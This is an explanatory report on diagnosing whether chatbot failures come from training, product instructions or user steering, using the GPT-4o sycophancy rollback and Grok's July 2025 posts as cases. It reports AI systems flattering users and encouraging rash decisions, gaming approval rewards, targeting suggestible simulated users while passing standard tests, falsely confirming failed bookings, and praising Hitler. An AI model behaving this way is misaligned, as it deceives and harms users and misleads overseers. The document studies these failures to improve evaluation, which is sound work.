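# Separating user-induced from model-induced failures in deployment feedback data

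## The possible causes of a failure and the data that report it

Companies that run AI chatbots learn about many bad answers from users, who press a thumbs-down button, write to the support desk, post a screenshot or complain angrily in the chat. The company's staff then have to work out what caused the failure. The fault may lie in the model, a large network of numbers (the weights) set by training, or in the product the company has built around it. The user may also have pushed the model towards the answer, knowingly or not. Each cause needs a different fix, so staff who misidentify the cause will leave the failure in place.

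Suppose a man writes to a chatbot company: "Your AI told me to quit my job. I did it that night and I have no savings." In the exchange he attaches, he describes a humiliating meeting, says he wants to resign before midnight and asks for the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot replies that the plan is brave and offers to draft the letter.

The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not why, and there are several possible causes. Training may have rewarded the model for agreeing with people, in which case thousands of other users are getting the same encouragement. The company may have added a line to the chatbot's standing instructions last week asking for warmer replies. The product may keep notes on past chats and have inserted one from March ("wants to be bolder") before the conversation, where the man couldn't see it. He may have asked the chatbot in its settings to skip warnings, or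 dismissed two careful replies earlier in the evening and copied only the last page. Chance also plays a part. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same message might bring a caution nine times in ten, and he happened to get the one reply without it.

A similar case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and urged "impulsive actions". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Even with access to its own training records, OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that several changes had together contributed to the behavior.

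### Three layers

The possible causes fall into three layers. Training covers everything that shapes the model's weights: the data, the human or automated ratings of the model's answers, and the learning method. The product layer covers everything around the weights that shapes the output. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, which the user usually doesn't see), the tools, the memory software, the handling of long conversations and the default settings. User steering is the effect of the user's own messages, settings and history.

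*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mainly divides causes into "system factors" and "contextual factors". System factors include both training and the system prompt, because they stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are things such as the task, the tools and the information in front of the model. This division suits an outside investigator. A company that has to fix a failure quickly has good reason to separate training from the system prompt, because it can change the prompt much faster than it can retrain the model.

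The April 2025 episode gives a rough idea of those speeds. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the updated model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. A rollback only works if an older, better model exists, and training a corrected one takes longer. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, each with a new round of post-training, the late stage in which developers shape a model's manner and judgement. User steering is the layer a company controls least, because it cannot rewrite what people type, though it can change how the product handles it.

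A memory's content comes from the user's past, but the company's software selects what to store and where to insert it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that, across three memory systems and five models, memory software produced more sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of being right) than giving the model the earlier chat. The step that extracts notes from the chat raised sycophancy substantially. The user's misconceptions are in the history either way, so the software causes the extra sycophancy. This report therefore counts a memory's content as user steering and the memory software as part of the product layer. The same split applies to custom instructions, the settings box in which users describe how they want to be answered.

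Outsiders easily underestimate the product layer because most researchers test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, which bypasses much of the product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat interface. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly and varying the sampling and reasoning settings changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. Part of the remaining gap may come from the weights, since the companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model runs in the chat interface.

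The gap between API and product results can be much wider for the kind of failure in the man's complaint. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theory. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as it did inside ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way, so no general correction factor can convert API results into product results. The same API endpoint also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart, so a complaint without a date and a version number may concern a system that no longer exists.

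### Cause as the effect of a change

This report needs a testable definition of "cause", so it uses an interventional one. A layer caused a failure to the extent that changing that layer alone would have changed the failure rate. The idea comes from theories that treat causes as things one could alter to alter the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses these theories, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

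Write *r*(*T*, *P*, *U*) for the failure rate with training *T*, product layer *P* and user steering *U*. If *P′* is some other version of the product, the effect of the product layer is

*r*(*T*, *P*, *U*) − *r*(*T*, *P′*, *U*)

and the effects of the other two layers take the same form. The formula contains a rate because the model's answers vary from one draw to the next, so a single transcript shows one draw and no more. It also contains a *P′*, which means that the answer depends on the alternative. "The system prompt caused it" is short for "this system prompt, compared with last month's".

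Engineers can estimate such rates by counterfactual replay, or regenerating a reply to a logged conversation with one component changed. Suppose the company does this 1,000 times for the man's last message, and the reply endorses his resignation in 30% of runs. (All figures in this example are invented.) The rate is 12% without the memory note, 28% with last month's system prompt, and 9% with the previous model, so the effects are 18, 2 and 21 percentage points. They add up to 41 points, more than the original 30, because some failures occur only when the new model and the memory note are both present, and these count toward both effects. When there is such an interaction effect, engineers can't divide the failure into percentages caused by the user and the model. It is more useful to list the changes and how much each would have reduced the failure rate.

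In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) varied one factor at a time to study a very similar failure, agreeing with a claim that the model should have corrected. To test the effect of training, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, many times with an AI judge scoring its answers, using a marking scheme that stressed either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases under the first scheme and 36.93% under the second, a difference of 2.95 points. To test the effect of user information, they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models, while a profile of someone else had little effect.

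The experiments establish that either the profile or the training can produce the symptom while the other stays fixed. They do not establish that profiles do more than twice the harm of training, because the researchers picked the 20 values on the grounds that a judge who stressed them was likely to favour sycophantic answers, trained only one small model, and used synthetic users. They also examined three collections of human preference ratings, which are often suspected as a cause, and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. But they trained no model on those ratings, so this part of the study describes a possible cause and does not test it.

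The average for user profiles covers a wide range across models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is poor at building profiles. A finding that the user's profile caused a failure is therefore specific to a particular model, whose training partly determined how much the profile mattered.

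The cause of a failure is separate from the blame for it. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing a scam letter is to blame for the scam, but the most effective intervention may be a change to training. The man who asked the chatbot to skip its warnings used a setting as its makers intended. His instruction was a cause if removing it would have changed the answer, as it might well have, but that does not settle whether the company should have offered the setting. Users' judgments are a poor guide to cause. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Participants frequently blamed themselves when it failed to return what they wanted, believing that a better prompt would have worked. They may have been right, but the prompt was the part they could vary, so they had little chance to discover any other cause.

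### What the feedback data record

Companies have two broad kinds of evidence about failures in use. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written report. Companies infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour, such as growing frustration in their messages. Conversation logs and outside incident records supplement both.

| Data | What they record | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
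| Thumbs ratings | A mark of good or bad on one reply | The reason, and all the replies that nobody rated |
| Written reports | The user's account, sometimes with a link to the conversation | Whatever the user could not see, such as the system prompt |
| Incident records | Harm that reached the press or that somebody submitted | Usually the prompts, version details and tool records |
| Conversation logs | The text on both sides | Events after the chat, and product settings unless the company stores them too |
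| Implicit signals | Changes of tone, corrections, repeated requests | Failures that the user enjoys or never reacts to |

Thumbs ratings are the easiest of these to count, but they usually cover very little. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over about 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. But in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 19% of conversations with a 2022 Meta research chatbot had at least one thumbs rating, so the rate depends a good deal on the product and its audience. Some users also say they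 rate often. In the survey of ChatGPT users behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), 23% of those who said how often they give thumbs chose "most times".

A small sample of ratings would be enough if it were representative, but neither the users who rate nor the replies they rate are a random selection. The hearts that Han and colleagues counted clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users seldom gave one to a refusal, even when refusing was right. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 79.8% of them positive, and warn that very good and very bad conversations may both be over-represented. They also found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs or decisions received more thumbs-up than the baseline. The man in the invented complaint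 might have pressed thumbs-up at eleven in the evening and written his angry letter a week later. *Working with AI* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, relies mainly on a uniform sample of about 100,000 Copilot conversations. It uses a second sample, of rated conversations, only to study the ratings themselves, because of the potential for "strong selection bias".

Written feedback carries more information than a thumbs up or down, but a written complaint may not describe a fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected negative feedback that users had typed into ordinary chats and used a model to sort it. The model classed 47.9% of it as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with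 the model on 86.1% of a sample. The feedback still helped models repair their answers. The larger of two models fixed the user's issue in 89% of real cases with the feedback, against 70% when it revised its answer without it. Reports of social or ethical concerns are probably scarcer than reports about a user's own task. When *Constraining Participation* asked ChatGPT users why they gave feedback, 94 cited comments on their own use case and 32 cited social or ethical concerns.

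Public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they can classify a harm by sector or type but seldom explain what caused it. Ezell and colleagues argue that to find a cause, an investigator needs the complete inputs and outputs of each component, the exact model and system version, settings such as the sampling temperature, and a log of recent changes. The developer holds most of this. For example, when a user reports a problem to OpenAI and includes the conversation's ID, staff can look up the matching activity log, which the people running an outside database cannot do.

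Nam and colleagues looked for implicit feedback by running an automatic sentiment test on the developers' messages. They found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most of the signals were negative. Satisfied people tend to stop typing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) counts positive feedback in just 1.25% of user messages, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found it rare, with negative feedback frequent in later turns. The sentiment test matched human labels in only 75% of the cases that the Google team checked, and it classified pasted error messages as anger until they added a step to remove them. It cannot score a user's opening message, because there is no earlier reply to react to. A user may also be frustrated by a correct answer that they do not understand.

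Frustration still accompanies real faults often enough to be worth investigating. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one of these conversations, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and received code that deleted entire rows. The fault was discovered only because the user ran the code, lost the data and reported it in the same chat.

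### From failures to reports

The number of reports that reach a company depends on much more than the number of failures:

**observed reports = conversations × failure rate × chance the user notices × chance the user reports + false alarms**

The fourth term applies only to users who have noticed something wrong. False alarms are reports where nothing failed, such as complaints about a proper refusal.

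If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week and encourages a rash decision in 0.1% of them, it fails 10,000 times a week. If 20% of the affected users notice, and 2% of those write in, the company receives 40 genuine reports. With 10 false alarms, the total is 50.

Then a newspaper runs a story about a man who quit his job on a chatbot's advice. The following week brings another 10 million conversations and another 10,000 failures. Readers of the story look at their own chats more critically, so 25% of users who encounter a failure now notice it. Of those, 3.2% report it, because they have learned that the company might care. That gives 80 genuine reports. False alarms rise to 20, since some readers now object to ordinary encouragement. The total is now 100 reports, double the earlier number, although the model has behaved exactly as before. A team that had changed the system prompt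 between the two weeks would be tempted to blame that change for the increase.

To measure failures without relying on users to notice and report them, the company can draw random conversations from both weeks, have people or an AI model grade them by one fixed standard, and compare the failure rates. If one conversation in a thousand fails, this takes a large sample, since 10,000 conversations would contain about ten failures. The company also needs permission to examine conversations whose users never complained. Even a real difference in the rates would not establish the cause, because the mix of users and topics may have changed between the two weeks.

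Feedback data suffer from selection bias when users are more likely to notice some kinds of failure than others, or more likely to report them once noticed. Users can see when code crashes, but bad advice about a marriage may look like good advice for months. If users notice 80% of coding failures and 5% of failures in personal advice, and are equally likely to report the failures they notice, then equal numbers of failures produce sixteen coding reports for every report about advice. A company that ranked repairs by number of complaints would therefore prioritize coding failures over equally common failures in advice.

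Changes in the terms can also offset each other. Suppose a new version of the chatbot doubles the cases of rash encouragement to 20,000 a week, but its warmth lowers the share of users who notice anything wrong from 20% to 10%. At the original reporting rate of 2%, those users send 40 genuine reports. With 10 false alarms, the total is 50, the same as before the change.

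## How user approval hid a failure in GPT-4o, April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed a pre-release trial with real users, who liked it. On 2 May OpenAI published a detailed account of how that happened. The update reached ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began the rollback on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and much shorter statement on the episode.

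The rollback replaced the whole update with the earlier model, and OpenAI described the replies afterwards as more balanced, so the update was at fault, but the rollback could not show which part of it did the damage. Sunday's change to the system prompt is harder to interpret. OpenAI credits it with reducing much of the harm, but that does not mean the old prompt had caused the flattery, because a new instruction can suppress behavior that came from training. It can also leave much of that behavior in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, describes system prompts as having a weaker effect than changes to post-training.

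### How the rewards shifted

To build an update like this one, OpenAI first trains a pre-trained model to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the reply, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights shape how the model behaves.

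OpenAI believes the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other changes in the April update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

A small example shows how this can happen. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI gave no weights.) Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.20 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.40 points above the candid one. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, the candid reply leads by

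0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.02

Training still favours the candid reply, but only slightly. Now suppose that another change to the rewards lowers the candid reply's score by 0.05 points. If that were the only change, the candid reply would still lead by 0.15, but with the thumbs signal added it falls 0.03 behind, and training begins to push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's engineers often test adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Either change in the example would also pass a test for flattery on its own. Only a test of the combined model could have exposed the problem, and OpenAI ran one.

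### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. If the groups are large, random assignment gives each about the same share of programmers, lonely people, people who seek praise and people with long chat histories. Both groups also use the product in the same week, so a newspaper story affects them equally. A difference too large to be chance is therefore an effect of the update.

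In the notation of the previous section, the test estimates *r*(*T′*, *P*, *U*) − *r*(*T*, *P*, *U*), where the mix of users *U* is the same in both terms. If the update also alters the memory software, *P* changes along with *T*, and the test measures their combined effect. People may also write differently to a warmer chatbot, and the comparison includes the effects of that change because the update caused it.

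An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such tests on the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, typically giving each version 10% of the traffic for a week. In one test, the two models had the same starting point and training data and differed only in the reinforcement learning algorithm. One algorithm produced 1.52% more "engagement breadth", a measure of how regularly people use the product, and the researchers could attribute the gain to the algorithm. OpenAI compared its old model with a new one that combined several changes, so its test could not have isolated the effect of the thumbs reward, whatever the result.

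The test missed the failure for a different reason, the choice of outcomes. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns, which all record whether people like the model or keep using it. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model can do better on every one of these measures.

Suppose each version answers 100,000 questions about personal decisions. The old model flatters in 5% of its replies and the new one in 15%. Users give a thumbs-up to 3% of flattering replies and 2% of the rest. The old model gets 2,050 thumbs-up and the new one 2,150, so approval rises by about 5% while flattery triples. A larger sample would only make the company more confident that the update was an improvement.

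OpenAI could have found the problem with the same randomly assigned groups by grading the replies each group received for sycophancy and comparing the results. It was making this kind of comparison by August 2025. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main chat model, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users, and 75% less common in replies to paid users, than with the most recent GPT-4o.

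The other checks in April were also poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, although the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help, rather than well-meaning users being told that a bad plan is brilliant.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. As an experiment, the check was much weaker than the A/B test. It involved few people and no random assignment, and it produced no figure to compare with the users' approval. But the testers were judging the model's conduct against the principles it was meant to follow, which the A/B test did not measure. OpenAI chose to launch based on the users'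 positive reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The news site The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found a version internally called "HH" too sycophantic. It also reports that HH had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. If this is right, OpenAI launched the update despite a specific objection, and the decision looks worse. Either way, one correct warning is weak evidence that expert testers are reliable in general, because OpenAI has not disclosed how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

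### Ratings as a training target

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to help train this update and to help evaluate it. Ratings can be a fairly independent check on a model that was never trained on them. Once they are part of the reward, training selects for whatever earns a thumbs-up, whether that is a better answer or a more pleasing one. A higher approval rate afterwards shows that the model learned to earn approval, but it is weak evidence that the answers improved.

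Han and colleagues demonstrated this unusually clearly at Meta. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction. They first checked it against ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them directly trained to win such reactions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward model's score had in training.

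| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give Love reactions at the end of a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn to users who had given no sign of leaving. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that ranked the three versions by Love reactions would have picked the one with the lowest helpfulness score and the most unnecessary goodbyes.

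Since only the weight differed, this A/B test could isolate the effect of the reward, which OpenAI's test could not do. The researchers assigned users at random but calculated the statistical error as though every prompt were independent, even though one user may send many. Correcting for this might make the 9.7% gain statistically insignificant, because it only narrowly passed the usual threshold. The 28% gain passed by a much wider margin.

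Nie and colleagues tested models that predict thumbs-up reactions and judged them unsuitable for direct use as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor scores these questions too low. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the researchers connect this to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The balance of positive and negative ratings differs greatly between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can be accurate by recognizing the topic without assessing the quality of the reply. It also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation. Using its predictions as a reward would therefore let differences between users and topics influence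 the model's training.

Meta kept the thumbs predictor for the smaller job of helping to rank candidate replies when engineers choose examples for the model to imitate. It also had reason to distrust any score that rises too fast. In the twelfth version of its character model, a reward model built on user traffic rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but one built on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement breadth barely changed and "engagement depth", a measure of how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9%. The main reward came from trained annotators, so this kind of overfitting isn't limited to thumbs. Meta's engineers now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. They still use engagement as the final test, however, and a flattering character that people enjoyed would pass it as easily as GPT-4o passed OpenAI's.

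### Failures confined to some users

An average over all users can also hide a failure that affects only a few of them. Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce such a failure. In each round of training, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, chat with users simulated by other language models, then trained it on those users' positive or negative ratings.

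In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

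The failure is hard to attribute because it is an interaction effect of the training and the user. An engineer who sorted the failures by user would find nearly all of them among suggestible people and might blame user steering. But before it trained on the ratings, the model had treated the same kind of person well. The failure would also barely show in an A/B test. If every suggestible user received harmful encouragement and nobody else did, the overall failure rate would rise by two percentage points, and approval would rise too.

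The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also had a second model remove training conversations it judged harmful. This helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Trained on ratings alone, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it instead learned to talk them out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

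The users were simulated, and the prompt spelled out their character traits, which real people reveal less clearly. The result held when the researchers stopped describing the gameable users as gullible, and harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that the incentive is sufficient to produce harmful behaviour under these conditions. It does not explain GPT-4o, whose flattery was broad enough for staff to recognize within two days of the full release.

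Memory, which the update also changed, is the most likely reason the GPT-4o failure would have differed between users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Memory could have affected some users without raising the average much. For example, if it raised the rate of flattery by ten percentage points for a tenth of users and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by one point.

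To measure how much memory contributed to the flattery, OpenAI would need to compare four groups: the old and new models, each with and without memory. Suppose the old model flatters in 4% of replies without memory and 5% with it, and the new model in 10% and 16%. Memory then adds one percentage point under the old model and six under the new one, and the five-point difference is the interaction effect. This is an average across users, so analysts would also have to compare users with different kinds of stored notes. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison, so memory plausibly contributed, but by an unknown amount.

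### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, and announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. In its first statement, OpenAI mentioned giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might catch advice that users come to regret, but would still miss flattery they continue to enjoy.

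OpenAI carried out the first promise within months. In the GPT-5 system card, it reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of prompts (lower is better). It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This raises the same difficulty as before, because a model trained against one grader may learn sycophantic behavior that the grader misses. OpenAI does not specify in the card whether a separate grader produced the published results.

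In October 2025 OpenAI introduced new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) cover those subjects and self-harm, but include no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but outsiders can no longer compare scores from one default model to the next.

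OpenAI has become more open about changes in behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) tells users that the updated model will offer a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful, and directs them to a system card that reports where the model did worse. The announcement does not mention an opt-in alpha phase, but OpenAI promised one only "in some cases", so it is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI ever held one.

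The promise about blocking launches is the hardest to check, because system cards cover only released models. The most informative case is the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced in simulated conversations with difficult users. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

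As in April 2025, one kind of test gave a warning while the results from live users were reassuring. But the live test had improved in an important way, because it now looked for bad replies instead of relying on approval. Its weakness is that the replies it looks for are rare. If one in 100,000 of the old model's replies is a bad answer about self-harm, a sample of a million replies from each model would include about ten such answers from the old model. Fifteen from the new model would be a 50% increase, but too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

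## How xAI traced Grok's July 2025 posts to its instructions

OpenAI withdrew its whole April 2025 update without isolating the part that had caused the flattery. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much smaller change to examine after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public on 8 July 2025. Grok replies on the social network X when users tag it in a post. xAI later attributed the praise to three lines in Grok's instructions.

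xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally added eleven retired instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, includes the full list. Several look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. Others described Grok as "maximally based" (slang for outspoken) and required it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

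*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the replies that followed. After a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When another user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed bad replies that morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m. Late on 11 July, the company apologized and began to explain what had happened.

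### Removing lines one at a time

xAI says it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one component to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used the same method in 2026 on its coding tool, Claude Code. xAI did not describe its procedure in detail, but a careful prompt ablation goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect logged threads in which the bot misbehaved, along with some ordinary threads for comparison.
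2. They regenerate the reply to each thread many times with the full instructions. If the bad replies don't come back, the replay lacks something that the live product had, and the later steps will reveal little.
3. They remove one line, keep everything else the same and measure the failure rate again. Then they restore that line and remove the next.
4. They compare each drop with the variation that chance produces. If about 8% of replies fail, two identical runs of 1,000 replies will often differ by a percentage point.
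5. They delete all the suspect lines and replay the original threads. xAI says it did this, using the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a word problem about workers and a puzzle. With the full prompt, all five sampled answers are 1. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changes one answer in five, which could easily be chance. Removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changes none. Removing the request to convert the units changes all five. Four of those answers are 60 and one is 30, apparently because the model followed the instruction to report a smaller number in that case. An instruction can therefore affect the answer when another part of the prompt is missing, even if removing that instruction alone changes nothing.

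Engineers also need to test lines in combination, because removing one at a time can mislead them. Suppose either of two lines alone would produce hateful replies 8% of the time, and the rate is still 8% with both. Removing one line changes nothing, so engineers would wrongly rule out both. If the failure instead needs both lines, removing either one stops it, and each looks like the sole cause. Testing pairs would reveal both situations. Eleven lines make 55 pairs, which is manageable, but there are 2,048 possible combinations in all. Testing every combination with 1,000 replies each would take about two million replies per thread.

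A complete test is practical when there are fewer components. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tried all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, including tools, memory and planning instructions. When a small Llama model answered questions that required several facts, adding a self-checking step to tool use lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding the same step to tool use plus reasoning instructions made almost no difference (0.215 against 0.220). Still, a formula that added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations, so testing components separately would have given a good first estimate. That may not hold for Grok, because Liu measured the quality of ordinary answers, whereas praise of Hitler is rare and may require several conditions at once.

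xAI named three "operative lines". One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI did not disclose whether each line was harmful alone or whether the failure needed all three. It did say that they led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced into a thread, including hate speech.

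### Users, instructions or training

On 9 July, Musk had instead emphasized Grok's compliance with users, writing that it was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated" (quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's report in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. But some of the replies came without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). People also goad chatbots every day, so their goading doesn't explain why Grok was so compliant on 8 July.

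xAI's statement called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model". It had two pieces of evidence, the ablations and the absence of trouble in its other services that used Grok models. The ablations are the stronger evidence, because the other services differed from the X bot in their users as well as their instructions. Together they make a good case that the product layer had changed and that the change mattered. They do not show that the model played no part. To test that, xAI would have to replay the same threads and the same eleven lines with a different model. If the other model refused to join in, Grok's training was also a cause. xAI published no such test.

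Changing the instructions can also suggest that the model is at fault, if the failure continues. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an Anthropic model kept attacking a real person after researchers had clarified that the person was real and off limits, which points to training. xAI distinguished between the prompt and the model a few days after its apology, when its new model, Grok 4, was searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this but noted in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

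Some outside experts blamed training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, and Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that chatbots start out from unfiltered online text. Such training probably made the replies possible, since a model has to learn an antisemitic meme somewhere, but it cannot explain the timing, because the training data did not change overnight. Neither expert had access to the model, and xAI gave outsiders little to check. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 that week without a system card.

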